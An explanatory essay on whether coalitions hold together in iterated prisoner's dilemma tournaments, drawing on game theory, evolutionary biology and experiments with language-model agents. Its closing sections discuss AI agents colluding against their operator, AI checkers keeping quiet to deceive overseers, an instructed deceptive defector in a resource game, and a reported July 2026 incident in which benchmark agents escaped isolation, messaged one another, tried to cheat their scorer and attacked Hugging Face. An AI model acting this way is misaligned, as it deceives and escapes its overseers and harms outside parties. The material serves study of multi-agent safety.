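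Sharing more than this brought no further improvement. In the cleaning game, the average reward fell from 4,613 to 4,313 when agents kept 18% instead of 25%, although with only five runs at each level the difference could be chance. When Willis and colleagues trained new agents without the gradual increase, partial sharing again did better than full sharing. They suggest that keeping a larger individual stake helps agents learn what their own actions achieve. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) report a similar result in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*. They gave each agent a weighted mixture of its own, its team's and the whole population's reward, and with some mixtures agents earned over 30% more than with full sharing across the population.

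One reply to Holmström's objection is to share no more than is needed, though the amount needed is still high. Another is to share in smaller groups, or between the two partners in a match. Holmström's own remedy was to bring in an outside party that takes the output if the team misses a target. A member then loses its whole share if its slacking causes the team to miss the target. A tournament prize works in a similar way, because the organiser gives it to someone else if the coalition doesn't finish first. Its weakness, as already described, is that no single member's effort decides the result when the coalition has a comfortable lead.

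### When several members defect together

Two members can also break an agreement together, as the pair of clones with a secret pact could have done in 2020. Game theorists have several tests of whether an arrangement would survive this. An example with three programs, A, B and C, each playing one round against each of the others, can illustrate two of these tests.

An outcome passes Robert Aumann's 1959 test, called strong equilibrium, if no group of players of any size can change strategies together and make all its members better off. If A, B and C always defect, each scores 2 points, but A and B could score 4 each by agreeing to cooperate with each other, so universal defection fails the test. Every other outcome fails too, because a program that cooperates could always gain by defecting alone.

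In 1987, Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed a less demanding test called coalition-proof equilibrium. It considers only joint changes that the players making them would stick to. The agreement between A and B doesn't count, because A could defect on B and score 6 instead of 4. Universal defection is therefore coalition-proof.

With code checking, a better outcome can pass even Aumann's test. Suppose all three designers submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so that each scores 6. If two of them switch to different programs, the third program, C, defects on both. The two can then score at most 8 points between them instead of 12, so at least one of them scores less than 6.

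An arrangement is in the core if no group could leave it and give every one of its members more. Suppose three designers share a prize of 6, and any two of their programs could win it without the third. If each designer gets 2, two of them can drop the third and take 3 each. The excluded designer can then offer one of those two 4 and keep 2. Whatever the division, some pair could do better by dropping the third, so the core is empty. A coalition that recruits more members than it needs to win may therefore have trouble agreeing on how to divide the prize.

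### Punishments that split a group

Repetition can stabilise arrangements that fail these tests. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) studies players who meet repeatedly and can agree to break an arrangement together, but can't commit to what they will do afterwards. Its opening example has three people, two of whom can share a room each month.

| | With Ann | With Bella | With Carol | Alone |
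|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's payoff | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bella's payoff | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| Carol's payoff | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

If this happened only once, no pairing would last. When Ann and Bella share, for example, Bella and Carol would both rather share with each other. Suppose instead that the game repeats every month, and everyone expects that if Bella leaves Ann for Carol, Ann and Carol will share from the next month on. Bella would then get 3 for one month and 1 afterwards, instead of 2 every month. She refuses if she gives the future at least as much weight as the present. Carol would gladly share with Bella, but she can't unless Bella agrees.

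The punishment works because it falls on only one of the two. Ali and Liu show that the same method works very generally. For each group that might break the agreement, a scapegoat is chosen in advance. If the group defects, the others punish the scapegoat as if that player had acted alone, and the rest of the group is forgiven. If players care enough about the future, joint defections are then no harder to deter than individual ones.

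The method fails only when the members' payoffs always rise and fall together, because then no punishment can hurt one member and spare another. Such a group acts like a single player and can secure whatever that player could.

With full sharing, every designer in a coalition receives the same amount, so rivals can't split the coalition by punishing one of its members. At any lower rate of sharing, their payoffs still differ, and sufficiently patient rivals may be able to exploit the difference. The extra sharing that does little to improve cooperation among learning agents could therefore still make a coalition harder for rivals to break up.

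Aligned interests can also weaken punishment inside a coalition. Ali and Liu point out that two Grim players who are punishing each other would both gain by agreeing to cooperate again, so the threat of punishment isn't credible if they can make such an agreement. Fixed programs avoid this problem because they can't renegotiate during a match, but it would matter if designers could revise their programs between matches.

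A punishment that favours the victim avoids the problem. Suppose a member that defects has to cooperate in the next round while its victim defects, and then both go back to cooperating. With the usual payoffs, the victim gets 5 points in the punishment round, so it wouldn't agree to cancel the punishment and get 3 instead. The defector scores 5 and then 0, as it would after a single defection against tit-for-tat, so the same threshold of 2/3 applies.

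### Open and secret payments

A group that gains overall from defecting together could use payments to compensate any member that loses. Ali and Liu find that whether such payments make joint defection easier depends on whether the other players can see them.

In their example, a firm buys goods worth 10 in each period from two suppliers, either of which could provide everything at no cost. In a single period, the core gives the firm all 10, because it can threaten to deal with only one supplier. Suppose they agree instead that the firm will keep 4 and each supplier will get 3. If the firm and one supplier break the agreement, they can divide the full 10 between themselves.

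When everyone can see how they divide it, the response can depend on the division:

- If the firm takes 4 or more, the firm keeps everything in all later periods. The supplier gets at most 6 once and then nothing.
- If the firm takes less than 4, the others ignore the breach and the old agreement continues. The firm has lost money in that period and gained nothing later.

Ali and Liu use a discount factor of 2/3, so the supplier's single payment of 6 is worth an average of 2 per period, less than the 3 it already had. One of the two would always lose by breaking the agreement, so they don't break it.

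Secret payments defeat this plan. The firm can give the supplier all 10 in the first period and keep everything afterwards. The supplier then averages 3.33 instead of 3, and the firm averages 6.67 instead of 4. The other supplier sees that they have broken the agreement, but not who took the money, so it can't tell which of them to punish. Ali and Liu prove that no other plan would work here either. A group that can pay its members secretly can always secure at least what it could get as a single player, which in this example leaves only outcomes in the core.

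Designers who share points or a prize usually pay one another outside the game, where nobody else can see the payments. Two members of a coalition could therefore agree to exploit the rest and settle the difference privately. Publishing the accounts of the coalition's official pool would show what each member had contributed, but it wouldn't reveal these side payments. Ali and Liu find the same contrast in a model of the labour market, where public wages allow workers to hold out together for higher pay, or firms to keep pay down together, but neither side can enforce such an agreement when wages are secret.

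## Whether coalitions survive selection

In an ecological tournament, a program's score determines how many copies of it appear in the next generation, so a coalition can fall apart without any designer deciding to betray it. A random change in a copied program (a mutation) can produce a disloyal member, which spreads if it outscores the others.

John Maynard Smith introduced the usual test of whether a population can resist mutants in 1972, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*. Let E(X, Y) be the average score of X against Y. Strategy A is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy B, one of these conditions holds:

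- E(A, A) > E(B, A)
- E(A, A) = E(B, A) and E(A, B) > E(B, B)

When a mutant program B is rare in a population of A, it meets almost nobody but A. Whether B spreads therefore usually depends on whether it scores higher against A than A scores against itself. If those two scores are equal, the outcome depends on whether A or B scores higher in the few meetings with B.

Members that sacrifice points for a leader fail this test. Southampton's ordinary members earn 3 points a round from one another, but a leader that appears among them earns 5. When leaders make up a fraction x of the population, a leader averages 5 − 2x and an ordinary member 3 − 3x. Leaders score more at every value of x, so they spread until no ordinary members remain. They then cooperate with one another for 3 points each.

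Coalitions of equals, whose members cooperate after a handshake and defect against everyone else, are harder to displace. In a long match against a member, a mutant without the handshake earns about 1 point a round. So does a mutant that gives the handshake and then defects, provided that the member retaliates for the rest of the match. But a mimic that differs from loyal members only by not defecting against outsiders does as well as they do, because mimics and loyal members all earn 3 points a round from one another and from their own kind. The coalition is therefore not evolutionarily stable. Selection doesn't favour the mimic in this population, but its numbers can grow by chance.

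A third type of program can break such a tie, so Odouard and Price (2022), in *Tit for Tattling*, use a stricter definition of stability, in which A must do strictly better against A than any mutant does. They are concerned about "spoiler" strategies, against which a mutant does unusually well. Reciprocating outsiders have this effect in a mixed population because a mimic earns more from them than a loyal member does.

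### Five generations with a mimic

Suppose one member of the leaderless coalition of 20 in the earlier field of 100 programs is a mimic. If the field contains l loyal members and o outsiders, a loyal member scores 297 − 2o points a round, an outsider scores 297 − 2l, and a mimic scores 297. Each program's number of copies in the next generation is its current number multiplied by its score and divided by the average score. The table gives expected numbers, so some are fractions.

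| Generation | Loyal members | Mimics | Outsiders | Loyal member's score | Mimic's score | Outsider's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | 1.0 | 80.0 | 137 | 297 | 259 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 1.3 | 87.7 | 122 | 297 | 275 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 93.4 | 110 | 297 | 287 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 96.4 | 104 | 297 | 293 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 97.7 | 102 | 297 | 296 |

The loyal members almost disappear within five generations. The mimic gains on the outsiders only while loyal members are attacking them, so its growth stops at about 1.6 copies. After that, the programs all cooperate with each other.

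A leader has the same problem. If the coalition instead consists of one leader and 19 ordinary members, the leader initially scores 335 points and the outsiders score 259. By the fifth generation, there are about two copies of the leader and fewer than one ordinary member for them to exploit, and the leader's score has fallen to 298. This matches Shalizi's prediction that leaders would lose their advantage along with their supporters.

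A larger coalition can win, because loyal members outscore outsiders whenever they outnumber them. In a field of 55 loyal members, 5 mimics and 40 outsiders, the outsiders die out. As they do, mimics grow faster than loyal members, rising from one in twelve coalition members to one in four. If 25 of the 60 members were mimics, however, the 35 loyal members would score less than the 40 outsiders and die out. The coalition would lose despite making up more than half the field, because mimics do not attack anyone.

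Once the outsiders are gone, mimics and loyal members score the same, and their numbers change only by chance. If chance leaves few loyal members, a small group of new outsiders can outnumber them and begin to spread. The handshake is then useless. Suppose it contains one defection, and a mimic doesn't retaliate when tit-for-tat defects once in return. Over those two rounds, tit-for-tat earns 5 points from a mimic and 6 from another tit-for-tat, while a mimic earns 4 from another mimic and 5 from tit-for-tat. Selection would slowly replace the mimics with plain tit-for-tat.

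### The secret handshake

A handshake can also help cooperation get started, as the economist Arthur Robson showed in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). He considered a population that always defects in single-round games. A mutant appears that sends a signal without reducing its payoff, cooperates with anyone who sends the same signal, and defects against everyone else. Robson called the signal a secret handshake because the rest of the population doesn't respond to it.

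*Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) lists eight possible strategies for a game with one optional signal. Each strategy specifies whether to signal, whether to cooperate with a player who signals, and whether to cooperate with one who stays silent. Three of them are enough for Robson's argument. The table gives the row player's points.

| | Against a silent defector | Against a secret handshaker | Against a false signaller |
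|---|---|---|---|
| Silent defector | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Secret handshaker | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| False signaller | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Secret handshakers score as much as defectors do against defectors, and more against each other, so they can spread from very small numbers. At 1% of the population, they average 1.02 points to the defectors' 1. But a later mutation can produce a false signaller, which sends the signal and defects anyway. Against a handshaker, it scores 5 points where another handshaker would score 3. Against another false signaller, it scores 1 where a handshaker would score 0. False signallers therefore replace the handshakers, and the population returns to defection. Robson concluded that cooperation in the single-round dilemma could only be temporary.

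He was much more optimistic about the repeated game, where his argument seemed to make cooperation "ultimately inevitable". A false signaller gets 5 points once and then faces retaliation. *Evolution towards efficient coordination in repeated games* (Demichelis, 2012) reaches a similar result for long games in which players use their opening moves as messages. Mimics also pose little threat to a coalition of equals when the outsiders always defect. A loyal member loses no points by being hostile to these outsiders, because they would never have cooperated with it.

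The handshake has to be new to the population. Heller and Mohlin point out in *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) that if the existing players already use every available signal some of the time, mutants have no unused signal by which to recognise one another. In a tournament, a longer opening sequence provides more unused signals but takes up more rounds.

### Green beards

Biologists know the same problem as the green-beard effect. William Hamilton proposed the thought experiment, and Richard Dawkins named it. As *Selfish genetic elements* explains, a green-beard gene gives its carrier a visible label, lets the carrier recognise the label in others, and makes it help those who have it. The label works like a handshake, and the carrier can end up helping an otherwise unrelated individual.

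A mutant that keeps the green beard but stops helping does better than one that still helps. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* notes that the effect therefore requires one gene, or several very closely linked genes, to produce both the label and the help. This is why biologists expected green beards to be rare. The clones of 2020 created a similar link between label and behaviour by checking for identical code, and MimicBot won by breaking that link.

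*A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* describes a real green beard, a gene that makes yeast cells stick to other cells with the same gene. The resulting clumps protect the cells from stress, but cells without the gene still reduced the fitness of carriers when the two grew together. The cells without the gene also lacked the label, so they are closer to outsiders than to mimics.

### Ways to keep false signallers out

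Cooperators can abandon a signal that false signallers have learned. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* compares this to fashion, where early adopters move on when a style becomes common. *A polychromatic 'greenbeard' locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba* (Gruenheit, Parkinson and colleagues, 2017) reports a natural system with many "colours" of beard. Variations in a stretch of amoeba DNA affect how strongly the cells' proteins bind, and the strength of binding predicts which partners cooperate.

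New signals restore cooperation only temporarily. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, modelled a cycle in which handshakers replace defectors, false signallers replace the handshakers, and then a group with a different handshake enters. As mutations become extremely rare, the population cooperates half the time on average. In simulations with more frequent mutation, cooperation could last for long periods. There was generally more cooperation when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and when exploiting a cooperator added little to the payoff. In some cases, however, a higher payoff for exploitation increased cooperation.

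Sending Wiseman and Yilankaya's signal lowers a program's score, but that doesn't make the signal honest if every sender loses the same amount, c. A false signaller then gets 5 − c from a handshaker and an honest one gets 3 − c, so the false signaller still gets 2 points more. The signal has to lower a false signaller's score by more than it lowers an honest member's. Odouard and Price list such a difference among the conditions for honest communication, along with a common interest between sender and receiver.

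Kinship provides a common interest. Under Hamilton's rule, as stated in *The green beards of language*, a gene for helping can spread when the helper's loss is less than the recipient's gain multiplied by the probability that the recipient carries the same gene. If a leader always defects, a member that cooperates instead of defecting loses 1 point and gives the leader 4, so tribute can spread if the probability is above 1/4. Compared with mutual cooperation, however, tribute takes 3 points from the member and gives the leader only 2, so the probability would have to exceed 1.5, which is impossible. Even perfect kin would do better to cooperate with each other, unless selection rewards very high scores disproportionately.

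Members of a coalition can't observe a mimic sparing outsiders, but reports about past behaviour could reveal it. In Odouard and Price's model, players meet a new partner each round and label one another as good or bad. Under stern judging, one of the rules they consider, players label as bad anyone who cooperates with a bad player. This would penalise the mimic if the coalition labelled outsiders as bad. Reports could be false, but Odouard and Price find that honest reporting and cooperation can support each other if players also judge one another's truthfulness and sometimes make mistakes. The mistakes keep players prepared for behaviour they would otherwise never meet. Programs in an ordinary tournament can't use this solution because they carry no information from one match to the next.

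### Tournaments that remove low scorers

Tournament organisers have used selection as a weapon against teams. After the competitions of 2004 and 2005, Baranski and colleagues proposed three formats meant to eliminate members that sacrifice themselves, which would leave their leader without support. Rogers and colleagues describe them as follows:

- The ecological format continues until one program fills the whole field.
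- In "remove worst overall", the organiser repeatedly removes the program with the lowest total over all round robins so far, until one remains.
- In "remove worst", the organiser does the same but counts only the latest round robin.

All three were moderately effective in tournaments without noise. Rogers and colleagues then tried them with 10% noise, using their BCH-coded team against the usual 18 rivals. The table shows how often a team member won in 500 runs.

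| Format | Team of two | Team of three | Team of four | Team of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary round robin | 48% | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| Ecological | 61% | 77% | 88% | 94% |
| Remove worst overall | 77% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Remove worst | 46% | 49% | 51% | 55% |

Noise reverses the result because it changes which programs score badly. Judging by the rivals' scores without noise, an ordinary member of a team of five would average about 2.2 points a round, compared with 2.4 for tit-for-tat and 2.6 for Adaptive. It would outscore some weak programs at first, but as those disappeared, the remaining rivals would mostly cooperate with one another and the member would fall towards the bottom. With noise, accidental defections damage the rivals' cooperation but not the members', so the ordinary members rank directly behind their leader and the organiser removes rivals instead. Each removal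 increases the team's share of the field and the proportion of the leader's points that comes from tribute.

The lower figures for "remove worst" come partly from chance. One unlucky round robin can eliminate a good program, and luck matters more as the field shrinks. A team of five still won far more often than the 22% expected from its share of the field. The next most successful program, a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, won 20% of the time. When Rogers and colleagues based each decision on several round robins, the team did better in all three formats.

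These figures measure whether the team produced the winner, not whether the coalition survived. Every format ends with one program or copies of one program, so tribute between different members has stopped by then. Members also could not change their rules during the competition. The ecological format copied loyal members exactly, so it never tested them against a mimic that played Gradual with outsiders. By the earlier estimate, such a mimic would have outscored them even with noise.

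### Programs that evolved a handshake

The Southampton team designed its handshake, but selection can also produce one. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017) studied 164 programs in Moran processes. At each step of a Moran process, one program, chosen with probability proportional to its score, produces a copy that replaces a randomly chosen program, so the population size stays fixed. Without mutation, one type eventually makes up the whole population.

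Knight and colleagues also trained three new programs for these contests. They made random changes to simple machines that choose a move from their current state and the opponent's last move. They kept the machines that most often took over a population after starting as half of it. Within fewer than 50 generations, two of the three programs had developed handshakes that nobody had written into them. One opens with two cooperations and a defection, then cooperates if its opponent has done the same, but retaliates if that opponent later defects. The third program, which trained with 1% noise, developed no handshake, although it also differed from the others in its number of states and the size of its training population.

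The researchers then placed every pair of programs in populations of 2 to 14. The program most resistant to invasion was Collective Strategy, by Jiawei Li and Graham Kendall. It cooperates on the first move and defects on the second. If its opponent does the same, it then cooperates until the opponent defects again; otherwise it keeps defecting. In populations of 14, a group of 13 copies defeated a single invader 99.8% of the time on average. The two programs with evolved handshakes followed at 99.7% and 99.5%. If all programs had scored equally, the 13 copies would have won 92.9% of the time.

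Against a single tit-for-tat invader, 13 handshakers each earn 37 points a round, 36 from one another and 1 from the invader, while the invader earns 13. When a single handshaker enters a group of 13 tit-for-tats, each tit-for-tat earns 37 and the handshaker earns 13. So programs with handshakes did less well as invaders. In populations of 14, Collective Strategy ranked 23rd as an invader, and the two evolved handshakers ranked 30th and 46th. The best invader, which never defects first against most opponents, took over the population 21% of the time, compared with 7% for a program with no advantage.

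A handshake is even less useful in an ordinary tournament because each program has few or no partners. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes a tournament of 176 programs. Collective Strategy outscored its opponent in about 160 matches, but it was not among the 15 programs with the highest average scores. None of those 15 was among the 15 with the most wins.

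Knight and colleagues did not test whether a handshake coalition can resist its own mutants. Collective Strategy cooperated with only one other program, Handshake, which also defects against any program that fails the opening test. Adding a mimic would not have been enough to test this, because each contest contained only two types of program, and a mimic gains on loyal members only when outsiders are also present.

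### Tribute on a grid

In *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Li, Kendall and colleagues looked for conditions in which even tribute could survive selection, since tribute-paying members quickly die out in an ordinary evolving population. They had every member begin as a leader and gave each leader a 70% chance per generation of permanently becoming a tribute payer. Copying a successful leader therefore also produces new supporters for it.

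The other change was to put the programs on a 200 by 200 grid, where each plays only its eight neighbours. The program with the highest score in a neighbourhood takes the square in the middle. Selection is therefore locally winner-take-all, so a coalition can expand if one member scores extremely well, however badly the others do.

A leader on the straight edge of a cluster has five members and three tit-for-tats as neighbors. In a long match, it earns 5 points a round from each supporter, 3 from each other leader and 1 from each tit-for-tat. With k supporters, it earns 18 + 2k points a round in total. A tit-for-tat surrounded by its own kind earns 24, so the leader spreads if it has at least four supporters.

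In the simulations, coalitions that began with 20% of the squares displaced each of six other programs, including tit-for-tat, Grim and Adaptive, within 200 generations. Against tit-for-tat, the coalition's numbers fell sharply until clusters formed, then grew steadily. When the coalition began with half the squares, tit-for-tat disappeared after 13 generations.

Whether a coalition survives depends heavily on the selection rule. In a coalition where 70% of members are supporters who pay tribute to leaders, two leaders earn 3 points each per round, a leader and a supporter average 2.5, and two supporters average 2 because they alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The overall average is 2.3. In a well-mixed population where programs are copied in proportion to their average score, such a coalition would need to make up about 61% of the population to outscore tit-for-tat.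 A coalition of equals that cooperated with one another would need just over half.

Li, Kendall and colleagues tested the coalition against outside programs, but not against a mutant that gives the handshake and never pays tribute. The mutant's copies would all remain leaders, so it would probably replace members of a cluster whose copies mostly pay tribute. Leaders on the cluster's edge would then have fewer than the four supporters they need to advance against tit-for-tat.

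## What this means for groups of AI agents

A tournament program follows rules that its designer fixed in advance. An AI agent built on a language model works out each step from its instructions and what it has read so far, so another agent can persuade it to change its behavior partway through a task. A stable coalition of such agents can be useful or harmful. A company that puts several agents on one job needs each of them to do its part, but it doesn't want them to work together against it. Shoppers don't want the pricing agents of rival stores to collude to keep prices high.

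### What carries over from the tournaments

Companies often run many copies of one model, much as Southampton entered many copies of one ordinary member. Southampton's copies all followed the same rules, but copies of a language model can behave very differently if their instructions or histories differ.

Unlike programs in a tournament, agents can often exchange messages, so they may not need a handshake. One agent can also tell the others what a member did elsewhere, which could expose a member that spares outsiders. But messages make deception easier, because an agent can promise to cooperate and then break its promise without penalty until somebody checks.

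Agents can also renegotiate. This weakens the threat of punishment, as Ali and Liu found, but it lets agents repair a failing arrangement.

The biggest difference is who owns the agents. A team of agents working for one operator resembles Southampton's team, which also had a single owner. The operator writes all the instructions and can reward the team as a whole. But when agents collude against their operator, the operator is the coalition's opponent and can read the members' messages, change their instructions or shut them down. Agents with different owners, such as the pricing agents of rival stores, are closer to the members of the Darwin Game coalitions, because each owner could gain by undercutting the others.

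The gain from defecting is also harder to identify for an AI agent than for a program in a tournament. The program gains points, which its designer wants. An agent's behaviour depends on what its training and instructions have led it to pursue, which a payoff table doesn't show. Experiments can at least show how agents behave under particular instructions.

### Teams of language models in a tournament

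In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) had language models play the iterated prisoner's dilemma in teams. They were testing the theory that, in people, repeated interaction combined with competition between groups produces more cooperation than either does alone.

Each tournament had six players, all running on the same model. In one version, everyone played everyone else as individuals. In another, the players formed two teams of three and played only members of the other team. In the combined version, they played both the other team and their own teammates. The prompt gave the usual payoffs but called the moves "action a" and "action b", so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" wouldn't influence the model. Every five rounds, the model drew up a plan, criticised it and revised it. Each player had a limited total number of rounds and could leave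 a match early.

Tonini and Galke ran each version five times with each of three models. The table gives the share of moves that were cooperative.

| | Qwen3 14b | Phi4 reasoning | Cogito 14b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| Teams, matches against the other team only | 23% | 13% | 59% |
| Teams, matches against everyone | 32% | 43% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most in the combined version, as the theory predicts. The third, Cogito, didn't, and it also gave the worst answers to questions about the rules and state of the game. Tonini and Galke suspect that it cooperated out of habit.

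Most of the increase came from matches between teammates, which made up 6 of the 15 matches in the combined version and don't occur in the version with matches only against the other team. If matches were equally long and Phi4 still cooperated with the other team 13% of the time, cooperating with teammates 88% of the time would bring its overall rate to 43%. For Qwen3 the figure is about 46%. The increase is therefore possible without any extra cooperation with the other team.

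Cooperation in the first round of a match also rose, although the prompt hid the opponent's identity and team in that round. Phi4 cooperated in 43% of first rounds in the combined version and 29% in each of the others. Tonini and Galke take this as support for the theory, but there is a simpler explanation. Two of a player's five opponents in the combined version were teammates, so cooperating with an unidentified opponent made more sense there than in the team version, where none were.

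A member could defect against its own team here, and Qwen3's members did. Their overall cooperation rate was 32%, so even if they never cooperated with the other team, they defected in at least 20% of their moves against teammates, again assuming matches of equal length.

The instructions may explain much of this. Players in the individual version were told to seek the highest personal score, those who played only against the other team were told to seek the highest group score, and those in the combined version were told to seek both. These two goals conflict because exploiting a cooperating teammate raises the personal score but lowers the group score. No version tested this explanation by pairing teammates whose only goal was the highest group score. The models were also small and well behind the leading models of late 2026.

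### Choosing a group and staying in it

Researchers can also study stability by asking agents which group they would prefer to be in. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) did this with GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3, which were by then about two years old or older. The agents had different strengths in areas such as mathematics and factual knowledge, and each belonged to exactly one group. A group's value depended on its best member in each area, minus a coordination penalty that grew with the group's size. Members shared this value equally.

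Guo and colleagues call a division into groups Nash-stable if no agent would prefer to join another group or be alone. Like the cartel model of d'Aspremont and colleagues, this definition covers leaving and joining but not cheating. In Guo and colleagues' study, an agent couldn't stay in a group and do less than its share, and a "deviation" was only a stated preference for a different group.

The prompt strongly affected how often the agents reached a stable division. Across 2,400 trials, they did so 41.8% of the time with a standard prompt, 58.4% when the prompt asked them to reason step by step, and 73.2% when it took them through a five-step comparison of possible groups. Even with the five-step prompt, at least one agent preferred to move in the remaining 26.8% of cases.

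Some of this instability came from inconsistent answers. A tournament program with no random moves always makes the same choice in the same position, but a language model may answer the same question differently the second time. Guo and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's choices became close to random when two groups differed in value by less than 0.15 per member, and the smallest difference in their game was about 0.08. An agent that answers consistently 95% of the time will be consistent on six close choices in a row only 74% of the time. Guo and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more for stability than perfect rationality.

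A division of agents into groups can be stable without containing any useful groups. In the paper's worked example with three agents, two of them are worth 0.10 each as a pair, and all three are worth 0.02 each together. By the same formula, each agent would be worth between 0.30 and 0.34 alone. The stable outcome is for every agent to work separately, so a high rate of stability doesn't by itself show that the agents formed teams worth keeping.

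### One uncooperative member

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du et al., 2025) measured how much damage a disloyal member can do to a group. It used GovSim, a simulation in which four agents share a resource such as a stock of fish. In each round, the agents discuss how much to take and then decide separately. The simulation ends after 12 rounds, or earlier if they take too much and the resource runs out.

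One of the four agents had instructions to be uncooperative in one of six ways, such as taking more than its share while sounding polite or making promises it planned to break. Before the simulation, a language model wrote several plans for this agent and scored them partly on how persuasive and hard to detect they would be. The model then revised the chosen plan after every round.

The table compares groups with and without the uncooperative agent. The last two columns show the average amount each agent collected.

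| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative | Collected, all cooperative | Collected, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12 | 6.0 | 120 | 55 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 5.2 | 120 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 3.5 | 58 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 2.0 | 51 | 23 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 62 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1.0 | 20 | 20 |

Cooperative agents kept the system perfectly stable only with the two GPT models, though the paper's summary states this as a general result. Mistral 7B's groups used up the resource in the first round even without a defector.

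These results show that a few words of instruction can make an otherwise cooperative model betray its group. An operator therefore can't assume that a team is loyal just because every member is a copy of the same model. The results don't show how often a model would betray its group without being told to, because the instructions told the models to do it.

Defecting also did not always benefit the defector. Kulshreshtha and colleagues report how unequally the agents shared the resource, so we can estimate the defector's share by assuming the other three took equal amounts. With GPT-5-mini, the defector collected about 99 units and the others about 40 each. It would have collected 120 by cooperating, because although it took more each round by defecting, the resource lasted only half as long. With GPT-4.1-mini it collected about 105, again less than 120. With Llama 3.1 405B it collected about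 75, more than the 58 it would have collected by cooperating. These figures are rough because the published averages combine all six kinds of behaviour.

The collapse of the resource punishes the defector here, but it harms the loyal members more. A team that shares an exhaustible resource needs to catch a defector earlier than two players of the prisoner's dilemma do, because the resource may be gone by the time retaliation begins.

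### Strategies that models write down

A language model can also write a complete strategy that plays the game for it. Willis and colleagues took this approach to the iterated game in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). Tonini and Galke cite the work's evolutionary simulations as evidence that prompts can steer populations of models towards cooperation. They also note that research of this kind has mostly left out groups, so its players had no teammates to defect against.

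When a model writes its strategy as code, the strategy is a fixed program like those in the earlier sections, and the model is its designer. Everything in those sections about handshakes, mimics and code checks, including Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, therefore applies to it.

Checking whether the agents themselves have identical code would be much harder. Knowing that another agent runs on the same model isn't enough, as the uncooperative member of the fishing group shows. The check would also have to cover the other agent's instructions and everything it had read since it started. Even then, an agent would have to predict what the other would do next.

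### Whether collusion among AI systems would hold

According to one argument, collusion among AI systems should be unstable. Suppose an operator uses several AI systems to check one another's work. They can deceive the operator only if all of them keep quiet, and the operator can offer a reward to any system that reports the others. Each system could gain by reporting the others, and each risks being reported first.

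Collusion should be harder to sustain in larger groups. Suppose it is worth 3 to each member if nobody reports it and 0 if somebody does, while the operator gives a reward of 1 to any member that reports. A member that is sure the others won't report will keep quiet. But if each of the others has an independent 1% chance of reporting, the expected value of keeping quiet is 3 × 0.99^k, where k is the number of other members. With 110 others, this falls below 1, so reporting is the better choice even though each of the others is very unlikely to report.

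The opposing argument is that copies with shared goals would have no such temptation. If every copy cares only about the same outcome, one that gains at the group's expense is worse off by its own standard. This is like full payoff sharing, except that the copies' goals are already shared, so they don't need to transfer points afterwards. A reward for reporting collusion would work only if it served the shared goal better than the collusion did.

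Copies may also make the same choice for the same reasons. Suppose there is a 99% chance that all the others keep quiet and a 1% chance that they all report. Keeping quiet is then worth 2.97 on average, however large the group is. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the members choose independently.

The copies' interests also depend on what their goals refer to. Two copies told to maximise "my score" have the same instructions but different interests. Tonini and Galke's individual players were in this position, and with Qwen3 they defected in 78% of moves despite running on the same model.

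### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Events at OpenAI in July 2026 offer a test of both arguments on much more capable agents. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. Each agent had its own task and was meant to work in isolation. Some found a way to leave messages for one another, and a large group went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

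OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They examined the message board and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

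About 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the agents stood to gain

Many of the tasks were impossible to complete as intended, because the specified weakness couldn't be used to break in. Agents with such tasks started looking for a way to cheat the program that scored them. Most hoped that Hugging Face's files would show how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 cited getting information about the scorer as a reason, and 89 mentioned task solutions or other agents' records. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system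 classify these reasons and didn't check the results in detail.

Agents therefore gave up little by joining. Each cared about its own score, but one general method of cheating would have helped all of them, so an agent could see a benefit in working with the others even if it didn't share their goals.

An agent could have done even better by reading the board, contributing nothing and using whatever the others discovered. This is the closest equivalent to a mimic. Wijk and colleagues say the agents didn't seem to do this. New arrivals usually joined an existing project without much thought about whether it would help with their own task.

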